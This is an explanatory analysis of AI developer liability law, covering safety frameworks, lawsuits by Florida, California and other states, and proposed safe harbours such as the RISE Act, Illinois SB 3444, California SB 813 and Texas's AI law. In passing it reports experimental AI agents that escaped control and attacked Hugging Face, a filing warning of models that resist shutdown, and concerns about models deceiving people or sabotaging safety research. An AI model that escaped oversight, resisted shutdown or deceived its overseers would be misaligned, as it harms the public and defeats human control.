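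### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

A safety framework contains promises, which a claimant can compare with what the developer did. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaking one is not automatically negligent. A company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and it would be perverse to penalize it for doing so. The claimant also has to show that the broken promise led to the injury. Someone injured by a pathogen, for example, would gain little by showing that the developer skipped a promised test for cyberattacks.

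A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on the wording of a developer's framework. OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. But OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

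The Midas Project alleged a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The allegation was not a negligence claim, but someone injured by a model under such a framework would probably face the same argument about what the framework meant. A developer can reduce this risk by promising less or using vaguer language. SaferAI's researchers already mark frameworks down for phrases like "we may consider", which carry less legal risk than firm commitments.

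A public promise might also support a claim of "negligent undertaking". Someone who takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to take it on. The claimant typically has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the promised protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim alongside claims for product liability and ordinary negligence. A claim based on a safety framework would be harder to make if the injured person had never heard of the framework, unless the developer's carelessness had increased the danger.

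### Misleading consumers

Developers also face legal risk if their public statements are false. Under US federal consumer law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Many state laws are similar. These rules make it easier for a government to prove deception than for an injured person to prove negligence, which requires showing what caused the injury.

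Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Fraud is the hardest of these to prove, because the state must show that OpenAI knew its statements were false, or did not care whether they were true, and that people relied on them. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT while knowing it was dangerous.

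Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each went to its own state court and alleged that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states also say that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups.

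The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating whether AI companies have committed unfair or deceptive acts. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing materials. It could then compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

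These cases mostly concern reassuring statements and hidden dangers, so they give developers little reason to fear publishing bad news. Accurately reporting a poor test result would help a developer defend against a deception claim, but it might hurt the developer if an injured person sued for negligence. Its lawyers' advice on whether to publish could reasonably depend on which lawsuit they expected.

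In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, both sides are using the company's disclosures. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, as The Vanguard USA reports in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times. In its defence, OpenAI points to the technical report it published after the attack and a separate independent report it commissioned. No court has yet tested the allegations.

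### Misleading investors

Investors can sue a company over false statements. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they must prove that the company misled them about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money by relying on what it said. The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public, because buyers can sue over an important misstatement or omission in the registration document without proving intent to deceive. A company preparing to go public therefore has good reason to list every serious risk it can think of.

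CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's registration document warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that might resist being shut down, and lawsuits over harm that its models cause. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them.

Other claimants can also read a developer's warnings to investors. In an amendment filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The non-profits quoted this in their complaint two days later. Securities law had encouraged Anthropic to be frank with investors, and the resulting warning gave the non-profits evidence that it knew how dangerous its work was.

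### Warnings, and the risks of silence

Disclosure can also protect a developer. Users who were clearly warned about a danger will struggle to win a claim that the company failed to warn them, and those who ignored the warning may recover less in damages. A warning is most useful when the person at risk reads it, such as a business deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its payments. A paragraph deep in a long system card is unlikely to count as a clear warning to a teenager. It also does nothing for the victims of a pathogen created with the model's help, who never had a chance to read it. Even a good warning does not always excuse a defective design if the developer could reasonably have made the model safer.

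Staying silent is also risky, because the parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from each other, and a jury may well think worse of a company that hid a damaging test than of one that published it. Florida's Attorney General has accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fortune. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a mass school shooting, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

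Claimants can obtain internal test results, so a developer that fears creating proof of what it knew may have more reason to avoid running a test than to avoid publishing its results. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because courts also consider what the company should have known. Publication matters more before a lawsuit starts, because it can show injured people that they have a claim and give their lawyers enough detail to keep a judge from dismissing the case before they can demand documents.

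Penalties for hiding bad news might also lead firms to publish less good news. *No news is good news*, an economic model of disclosure under the threat of lawsuits, describes a manager who knows whether the firm is doing well or badly. Publishing good news is costly, and hiding bad news is risky because it may come out anyway. In the model, the threat of lawsuits can make investors less suspicious of silence, presumably because they expect a manager with bad news to be afraid of hiding it. A firm with good news then has less need to publish it. If AI developers behaved similarly, stronger penalties for concealment could bring out more bad test results but fewer good ones.

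### The reasons developers give

Developers often cite competition as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic and Google both gave competitive reasons to the Foundation Model Transparency Index's team. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, data from other companies and several other sources. xAI similarly argued in its challenge to California's training-data law that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

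These explanations are believable but not strong evidence against a fear of lawsuits, because a company worried about being sued has little reason to say so. A detailed list of books used in training, for instance, might help their authors sue for copyright infringement. A developer could withhold the list for that reason and still truthfully call it a trade secret.

What companies withhold is perhaps a better guide to their motives than what they say. Companies in the transparency index disclose little about their computing power. Competition seems a likelier reason for this than fear of liability, because such figures could help a competitor but would rarely help an injured person win a lawsuit. Most of the companies also did not publish results from pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Those results could be useful to a claimant, so fear of liability might explain their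 absence, but so might the cost of testing, a lack of interest from customers, or not having run the tests.

Differences between companies also suggest that liability doesn't fully explain why developers withhold information. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that injured people could sue in the same courts, yet Anthropic published its risk tests and xAI disclosed nothing about its models' risks. Anthropic may have had better results to report, or customers who cared more about safety. Fear of lawsuits may still have kept some results private, but neither the companies' stated reasons nor their pattern of disclosure shows that it was the main cause.

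## How would a safe harbour against lawsuits work?

Legislators have proposed or passed several legal protections for developers, though nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits is the main reason developers withhold information. A federal bill would protect developers whose products are used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals. An Illinois bill would have protected developers after a catastrophe, and an early version of a California bill would have helped those with a safety certificate. Only the Texas protection is in force. It gives some companies that follow a recognised risk framework a defence against state penalties, but it does not stop an injured person from suing.

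### Immunity for publication: the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the U.S. Congress in June 2025. The bill would make developers immune from claims over errors that their products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. Such a professional, for example a doctor or a lawyer, has a licence to practise, a duty of care to clients and independent judgement in using tools. The bill's opening findings justify the immunity on the grounds that professionals already have to understand the tools they use, and need clear information from developers to do so. The developer would have no immunity from a claim by someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms at home, because no professional is involved.

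The bill also covers companies that aren't frontier developers. A company counts as a developer if it trains or modifies a product, controls its design, or sells it under its own brand. A small firm that puts its name on OpenAI's model could therefore claim the immunity, though it would need OpenAI's help to describe where the training data came from.

"Errors" include false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and any failure to do something the product presents itself as able to do. The first half of this definition is close to an ordinary description of negligence, so the immunity would cover many of the claims injured clients are most likely to win under existing law.

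To qualify, a developer has to provide three things before release:

- a public model card, which covers the sources of training data, the methods and results of its tests, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards
- a public model specification, which includes the system prompt, any "constitution" or similar document used in training, and the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers
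- clear documentation that tells professionals about the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it is suitable for.

The specification is probably the most demanding of the three. Even Anthropic, the only company in the AI Safety Index to publish both its system prompts and its behaviour documents, would have to add the raters' instructions. The model card could be easier, because it only has to match the model cards of the developer's peers. If every developer published less about its training data, all could still meet that test.

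The RISE Act would let developers redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and would require a written justification with each redaction. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which also allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety, and it may be too strict. A system prompt might tell a model how to recognise someone who is trying to make a pathogen, and publishing that passage could help them avoid detection. A developer that withheld the passage would risk losing its immunity. The RISE Act has no redaction clause for the model card.

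A court would examine these documents after someone sued, and no official would check them in advance. The developer would normally have to show that it qualified for the immunity.

The developer would lose its protection for reckless or wilful conduct. It would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new way the product fails. A developer that missed this deadline would lose its immunity only if the missing update caused harm after the deadline. State-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive. Clients could also still sue the professional, because the bill protects only developers.

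The bill covers conduct from 1 December 2025 onward. If Congress passed it unchanged, it would therefore cover errors that had already injured people. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### Immunity for catastrophes: Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's safe-harbour bill, SB 3444, would have applied to any developer that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power. It had no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could have qualified.

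The bill joins its two conditions, publication and the absence of intent or recklessness, with "and", so a developer would have had to meet both to receive immunity. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) interprets the bill the same way.

The publication condition had several exceptions, though. A developer could have relied on any of the following:

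- Similar models: it did not have to publish anything for a new model if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model that it had already evaluated in much the same way.
- EU rules: a developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.
- A federal agreement: a developer with a similar protocol could give a federal agency access to its models for testing, and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of public models.
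- Another state's law: a developer that complied with a substantially similar framework in another state would count as complying with the Illinois Act.

California's SB 53 would probably have qualified as a similar framework, since it requires large developers to publish documents on most of the same topics. If so, those developers could have gained immunity in Illinois for publishing what California already required, and the Illinois bill would have led them to disclose little new information.

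The EU and federal exceptions should also have been drafted more clearly. A developer that used either one would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", but that subsection contains both the duty to publish and the ban on recklessness. A reckless developer could argue that an agreement with a federal agency satisfied both. A court would more likely decide that the agreement replaced only the publication duty, because the agreement has nothing to do with how carefully the developer acted.

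The definition of critical harm would have produced some strange results. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people with a pathogen and seriously injure nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but if the terrorist killed 100, the developer might owe nothing. If a model attacked a power grid without meaningful human intervention, the attack could count as a critical harm. If a hacker directed the same model step by step, the attack would fall outside the definition and the developer would face ordinary liability.

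The developer would have had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. It could have promised to monitor the model for dangerous use, stopped after a month and kept its immunity, unless stopping was reckless. It could also have redacted trade secrets and "proprietary information" from its protocol and report without the written justification that the RISE Act requires. Nobody would have reviewed either document. A developer that used the federal exception would have had to certify to the state's Attorney General that it had an agreement, and the bill banned false statements only in that certificate. Claimants could still have argued that a false report did not meet the publication condition.

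After a critical harm, injured people could have won by showing that the developer was reckless, had broken its protocol before release, or had failed to publish the required documents. They could also have sued whoever misused the model, but that person would rarely have had enough money to compensate 100 families. The Act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, such as those in the FRONTIER Act.

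State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill on 4 February 2026. OpenAI supported it, which PPC Land describes as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed it. The Illinois General Assembly's record shows that the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times before the bill stalled in May, and as of July BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action. Both companies did support SB 315, the disclosure and audit law that Illinois adopted, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

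### A presumption for certified models: California's SB 813

California's SB 813 originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep their records, but in March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. These bodies would audit developers and certify models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage.

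The original wording gave strong protection. If a model held a certificate from one of these bodies at the time of an injury, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The defence was not limited to developers, so a hospital that used a certified model might have relied on it too.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) objected that immunity makes people less careful and forces victims to bear losses that are not their fault. It also raised concerns that the Attorney General would have to designate at least one certifier, could not modify its plan for certifying models, and would rely on it to audit its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had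 the expertise to qualify.

In May the defence became a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". This would have protected developers much less. Suppose a certified model injured someone and an expert testified that the developer's tests were inadequate. If the court accepted this as contrary evidence, the presumption would no longer settle whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The certificate might still have helped the developer get weak cases dismissed early or settle for less.

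McNerney removed the presumption in an amendment on 5 January 2026, while the bill was still before the Appropriations Committee. The new version put the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations, under a state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although its cost section repeats the old estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts.

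None of the legislature's published analyses explains why McNerney dropped it. One likely reason is opposition from lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people. A group of them, the Consumer Attorneys of California, had opposed the bill since 2025 and was still listed as an opponent in January 2026, but was off the list by July. This is weak evidence, because at least one technology industry group had also left the list. Cost may also have mattered, since the Appropriations Committee had warned that the presumption could lead to more complex trials, at about $10,500 for each day in court.

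Removing the presumption did not win over the technology industry. TechNet, an industry group, complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because developers no longer had a specific legal reason to seek certification.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption of reasonable care. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organizations and procedures for removing them. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier can charge a developer market rates, but its pay cannot depend on its findings.

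The closest thing to legal protection is a clause that an Assembly committee added in July. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has examined the system under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of care, and the claimant can argue that the audit was poor or that the developer ignored it. Courts could probably have considered such evidence without the clause. Under a separate clause, failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

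The law also adds little to public disclosure about particular models. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings about developers. Virginia's governor had already approved a law on independent verification organizations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this framework the first in the nation.

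### A defence for following a standard: Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies of any size that develop or deploy AI systems in Texas. Most of its bans depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system meant to encourage suicide or crime, or one meant to discriminate unlawfully.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, although agencies can also sanction people they license. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation carries a penalty of up to $40,000 a day.

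The Texas law gives defendants a complete defence if they discover the violation themselves in certain ways. One is an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework or with another recognised framework. Companies that find the violation through their own testing, or because someone complains, do not need to follow a framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's guide to the law, describes the clause more broadly, as a safe harbour for "substantial compliance", but a company that follows NIST's framework and never discovers its violation has no defence under this clause.

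The defence gives a large company a reason to run tests, which might reveal that one of its teams had intended to discriminate. It is a little hard to picture a company discovering its own intent this way.

The defence does not require the company to publish anything, or even to correct the violation. But a company that wants to use Texas's 60-day period to avoid a lawsuit must correct the violation and send the Attorney General a written statement. The Attorney General can also demand information about a system's training data, performance and known limitations after receiving a complaint, but the law does not require the company to publish it.

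Texas's AI law also presumes that every defendant took the reasonable care it requires, even without a certificate or published document. This presumption probably makes little difference, because few of the law's bans depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The law does not give private individuals a right to sue over violations, but it does not grant immunity from ordinary negligence claims.

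### A hidden fault in a hospital

Suppose a frontier developer sells hospitals a model that recommends drug doses. Its testers find that the model recommends too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, but the published model card omits this. A doctor follows the recommendation for one such patient, who has a severe stroke. Under ordinary law, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for negligence or failure to warn. The test results would be strong evidence against the developer if her lawyers could obtain them.

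Of the four designs, only the RISE Act was written with a case like this in mind. If the developer knew about the fault before release and left it out of its documentation for doctors, it would not have met the conditions for immunity, and the patient could sue as usual. If the documentation did mention the fault, the patient could still argue that a model card that omitted it was less rigorous than those of the developer's peers, but the outcome would be less certain. The doctor would also be in a weaker position because they missed the warning.

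The result changes if the developer discovered the fault after release. If it did so on 1 March, for example, it would have until 31 March to update its documents. If the patient had her stroke on 20 March, the developer would still be immune unless it had been reckless. She might argue that selling the model for three weeks without warning anyone about a potentially fatal fault was reckless, and she could well be right. If she lost that argument, and the doctor had reasonably trusted the model, nobody would have to compensate her.

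If the patient had her stroke on 10 April, the developer would lose its immunity only if the missing update caused her injury. The developer could reply that her doctor never read model cards, so an update would have changed nothing. She would then have to show that someone, such as a hospital pharmacist who checked the documents for changes, would have acted on the warning. In either version, she would need the developer's internal records to prove when it learned of the fault. She might never see them if a judge accepted the claim of immunity early in the case.

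The Illinois bill would not affect her claim, because one injured patient is far below the threshold. It would not apply even if the same fault injured 100 patients, because a doctor approved each dose and so the model did not act without meaningful human intervention. The bill might apply to those injuries if the model controlled the drug pumps itself and its conduct would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would then have immunity if it had followed its protocol, published the required documents and not been reckless. Releasing the model despite knowing about the fault would be good evidence of recklessness. But the omission from the model card might not matter in itself, since the transparency report required by the bill only has to summarise the tests that the developer's own protocol called for.

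Under the original version of California's SB 813, a certificate could have defeated the patient's claim against the developer unless the omission was intentional misconduct. Under the May 2025 version, she could have overcome the presumption with the developer's test results, if she had them. Both versions applied if the model was certified when the injury happened, so a certificate the developer obtained by hiding the fault would apparently have counted until the certifier withdrew it. Under the law as signed, the developer could offer an audit as evidence of care, and she could reply that the auditors never heard about the fault. A separate California law, AB 316, prevents the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives a misdiagnosis as an example of a harm AB 316 covers.

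In Texas, careless dosing advice would not violate the AI law, because the developer did not intend anything the law bans. The defence would therefore be irrelevant, and the patient could bring an ordinary negligence claim. The developer might still cite its compliance with NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable care. The Texas law would help the patient slightly by requiring her healthcare provider to tell her about its use of AI by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, so she would know that there was a developer to sue.

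The table compares the four designs. The California column describes the May 2025 version of the bill, because the signed law contains no safe harbour.

| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 813 (May 2025) | Texas AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Federal bill | Stalled in May 2026 | Protection removed before the bill became law | In force |
| Type of protection | Immunity | Immunity | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Complete defence |
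| Who gets it | Developers of AI products that licensed professionals use | Developers that have trained a frontier model | Developers of certified models and applications | Any company or person the Attorney General sues under the law |
| Claims covered | Errors during professional work for a client | Critical harms | Personal injury and property damage | State penalties |
| Main conditions | Publish a model card and specification; give professionals clear documentation | Publish a protocol and report, or use an exception; follow the protocol until release | Have a valid certificate when the injury happens | Discover the violation through testing, feedback, state guidelines or, with a recognised framework, internal review |
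| Who checks | A court, after a claim | A court, after a claim | A private certifier, then a court | The Attorney General and a court |
| What defeats it | Recklessness or wilful misconduct; a late update that causes harm | Recklessness or intent; breaking the protocol before release | Contrary evidence that the court accepts; loss of the certificate | Failure to discover the violation in a listed way |
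| What an injured person could still do | Sue the professional; sue the developer for fraud or if it fails the conditions | Sue over smaller harms; prove recklessness or a failed condition | Sue the developer with evidence of carelessness | Bring an ordinary claim |
| The hospital patient | Could sue if the developer hid the fault from doctors at release; harder if it learned of the fault later | Unaffected | Could sue, but would need evidence such as the internal tests | Unaffected |

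## Would a safe harbour increase disclosure, and would it reduce care?

A safe harbour can affect both whether a developer publishes what it knows about a risk and whether it pays to reduce that risk. It can improve one decision and worsen the other, depending on what the developer must do to qualify.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer finds that its model could help people attack payment systems. Publishing the finding would bring in $20 million from business customers who value openness, but competitors would learn secrets worth $5 million. The model has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. A better filter for dangerous requests would cost $16 million and lower that chance to 1%.

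In an illustrative case, a harm leads to $2 billion in claims. A developer that had disclosed the risk would pay the full amount, because its own document would help prove the claims. A developer that had kept quiet would pay only $1 billion on average, because some claims would fail for lack of evidence.

With no special rule, the developer can expect these results, in millions of dollars:

- Stay silent without the filter: −(2% × 1,000) = −20
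- Stay silent with the filter: −16 − (1% × 1,000) = −26
- Disclose without the filter: 20 − 5 − (2% × 2,000) = −25
- Disclose with the filter: 20 − 5 − 16 − (1% × 2,000) = −21

Staying silent without the filter is the cheapest choice, but only by $1 million. Suppose a law halves the damages for any developer that discloses. Disclosing without the filter then gives 15 − (2% × 1,000) = −5, and disclosing with it gives 15 − 16 − (1% × 1,000) = −11, so the developer publishes its finding and doesn't buy the filter.

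The table includes two other rules. One requires disclosure and offers no shield, and the other halves damages only for developers that both disclose and install the filter.

| Choice | No rule | Shield for disclosure alone | Compulsory disclosure, no shield | Shield for disclosure and the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, no filter | −20 | −20 | Not allowed | −20 |
| Silent, filter | −26 | −26 | Not allowed | −26 |
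| Disclose, no filter | −25 | −5 | −25 | −25 |
| Disclose, filter | −21 | −11 | −21 | −11 |
| What the developer does | Neither | Discloses only | Both | Both |

The filter costs $16 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, so society would benefit if the developer bought it. A shield for disclosure alone does not get the developer to buy it, but here it does not reduce care either, because a silent developer was already skipping the filter. Expected harm is $40 million with or without the shield, victims can expect to recover half, and the public gains only the information disclosed.

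Compulsory disclosure and the stricter shield both reduce expected harm to $20 million. The developer pays for all of that harm under compulsory disclosure but only half under the shield, which leaves the victims to bear the other $10 million.

### Which assumptions matter

The filter saves the developer $10 million in expected damages if a court would award $1 billion, and $20 million if it would award $2 billion. A $16 million filter is therefore worth buying only if the developer faces the higher award, but a developer would buy a filter costing less than $10 million under any of these rules.

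The shield would also have a different effect if the developer would have disclosed anyway. If openness brought in $22 million instead of $20 million, disclosing with the filter would give −19 with no rule, which beats silence. A shield for disclosure alone would then lead the developer to drop the filter, because disclosing without it would give −3 and disclosing with it −9. Expected harm would double and the public would learn nothing new.

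Large developers in California are close to this position, because SB 53 already requires them to disclose. A safe harbour granted in return for the same documents could reduce their incentive to take care.

The assumption that silence halves the damages is also doubtful, because claimants may obtain the test results anyway. If a silent developer expected to pay more than $1.05 billion in damages, silence would cost it more than $21 million, and it would disclose and buy the filter even without a safe harbour.

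The example also assumes that the developer can pay. A developer that had only $1 billion would pay no more after disclosing than after staying silent, so it would behave as if it already had the shield. Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Chen et al. reach a related conclusion in an economic model of AI products. They find that liability cannot produce the best outcome when companies can aim their research at reducing extreme risks, and that rules limiting those risks can work better.

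Finally, the example leaves out what outsiders might do with the information. Suppose researchers read the developer's report and suggest fixes that lower each risk by a tenth, to 1.8% without the filter and 0.9% with it. With no rule, disclosing with the filter now gives −19, which is again better than silence at −20. If a shield then rewarded disclosure alone, the developer would drop the filter, and expected harm would rise from $18 million to $36 million.

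The case for a safe harbour is stronger when outside scrutiny mostly benefits people other than the developer. A published finding might help ten other companies fix the same fault. The developer gets nothing in return, so it may stay silent even though disclosure would make everyone safer. A safe harbour could then be worth having even if it did not improve the developer's own safeguards. But a detailed report might also help attackers more than researchers, which would weaken the case for a safe harbour.

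### Legal certainty and investment

Dean Ball makes the fullest case for a shield from tort liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote as a fellow at the non-profit Fathom. He objects that tort law leaves the first serious rules for frontier AI to judges and juries who have no expertise in the subject and decide only the cases that happen to reach them. He argues that one bad decision could delay American developers while they compete with China. He also cites the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find affordable insurance because nobody could predict what courts would do.

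A company that cannot estimate its liability may cancel a useful product even if it could have afforded the average cost. The worked example does not capture this effect because it uses average damages. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a representative of Fathom makes a similar case for a presumption of reasonable care, citing clearer liability and insurance among the benefits.

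Ball also compares AI to other technologies that support much of the economy. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and an electricity company is liable for a fire caused by a badly maintained power line but not for what its customers do with the power. He would therefore protect certified developers only against claims over misuse by others. If a model escaped during testing and defrauded people, its developer could still be liable.

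His comparison is somewhat persuasive, but a developer has much more control over misuse than an electricity company does. It can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, while an electricity company can't stop a burglar from using its power to run a drill. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their experience is better evidence for granting protection in return for strict regulation than for granting it in return for a published document.

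Another worry is that victims will sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and someone got hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it was barely to blame. A court could still find that Anthropic had taken reasonable care, but by then it would have paid to defend itself.

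### Candour and better standards

Supporters also expect a shield to make developers more open. *Catastrophic Liability* presents this as an exchange in which responsible developers get lower liability and regulators get the information they need for effective oversight. The worked example supports this if the developer withholds information because it fears lawsuits. If it is mainly protecting trade secrets, halving its damages may not be enough to persuade it to disclose.

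Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is more concerned with who will write the technical standards. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that governments know too little to write them, and that leaving the job to industry lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), she and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the goals and license competing private regulators to work out how to meet them. For example, a government might require that a model not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do, and a private regulator would then design the tests.

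Hadfield's system would require developers to hire a regulator or face penalties, so it does not depend on a shield against lawsuits. Ball borrowed the idea but made it voluntary, rewarding developers who join with legal protection. Hadfield has also supported that version. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, she and Andrew Freedman of Fathom presented California's SB 813, which then offered protection in return for compliance.

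Hadfield also suggests a way to get information without a safe harbour. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and report, in confidence, what they know about each model's training, capabilities and risks. They would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent reports. Claimants would not normally see the reports, so developers would have less reason to fear writing them. But customers and independent researchers would not see them either.

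In 2024 the policy research organisation RAND published a guide by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey to US tort law for large-scale AI damage, summarised in *AI Liability* (2024). The guide covers developers whose models cause harm directly and those whose models other people use to cause it. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later panel that proposed six tools for making AI safer without blocking innovation. These included both safe harbours and courts, so the panel did not treat safe harbours as a replacement for lawsuits.

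### Weaker deterrence and uncompensated victims

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a shield narrows a developer's incentives to the measures the law lists, whereas ordinary liability rewards anything that reduces risk at a reasonable cost. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he also called for frontier developers to face strict liability, a much stricter standard than exists now.

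In the worked example, paperwork could replace care if the shield required only a compliance report that cost $1 million and left the risk at 2%. The developer would file the report for a payoff of 15 − 1 − 20 = −6, far better than staying silent. Adding the filter would lower the payoff to −12, so the developer wouldn't add it.

A shield can also encourage a developer to overspend. If the shield required a $22 million filter, the developer would buy it (−17 against −20), although the filter would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. Lawmakers therefore have to choose the right precautions and update them as models change.

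The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach when it reviewed the original version of SB 813. It also saw a worse problem, which was that only intentional misconduct would have defeated the shield, so a company using a certified model had a reason not to look into the model's dangers. The committee imagined a firm that saw serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the firm or the developer.

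Trial lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but one of their arguments is hard to answer. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the committee that a developer can already cite its compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. A shield therefore makes the most difference when the standard is bad, because a court might otherwise have decided that compliance was not enough.

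Ball is right that lawsuits are a wasteful way to help victims. He notes that the federal programme for vaccine injuries gives victims an estimated 85% of its money, compared with about half in tort cases. But that programme pays people who can no longer easily sue. A liability shield without a similar fund saves legal fees by leaving some victims with nothing. Anthropic made this objection to the Illinois bill more bluntly, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026).

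### Who checks the standards?

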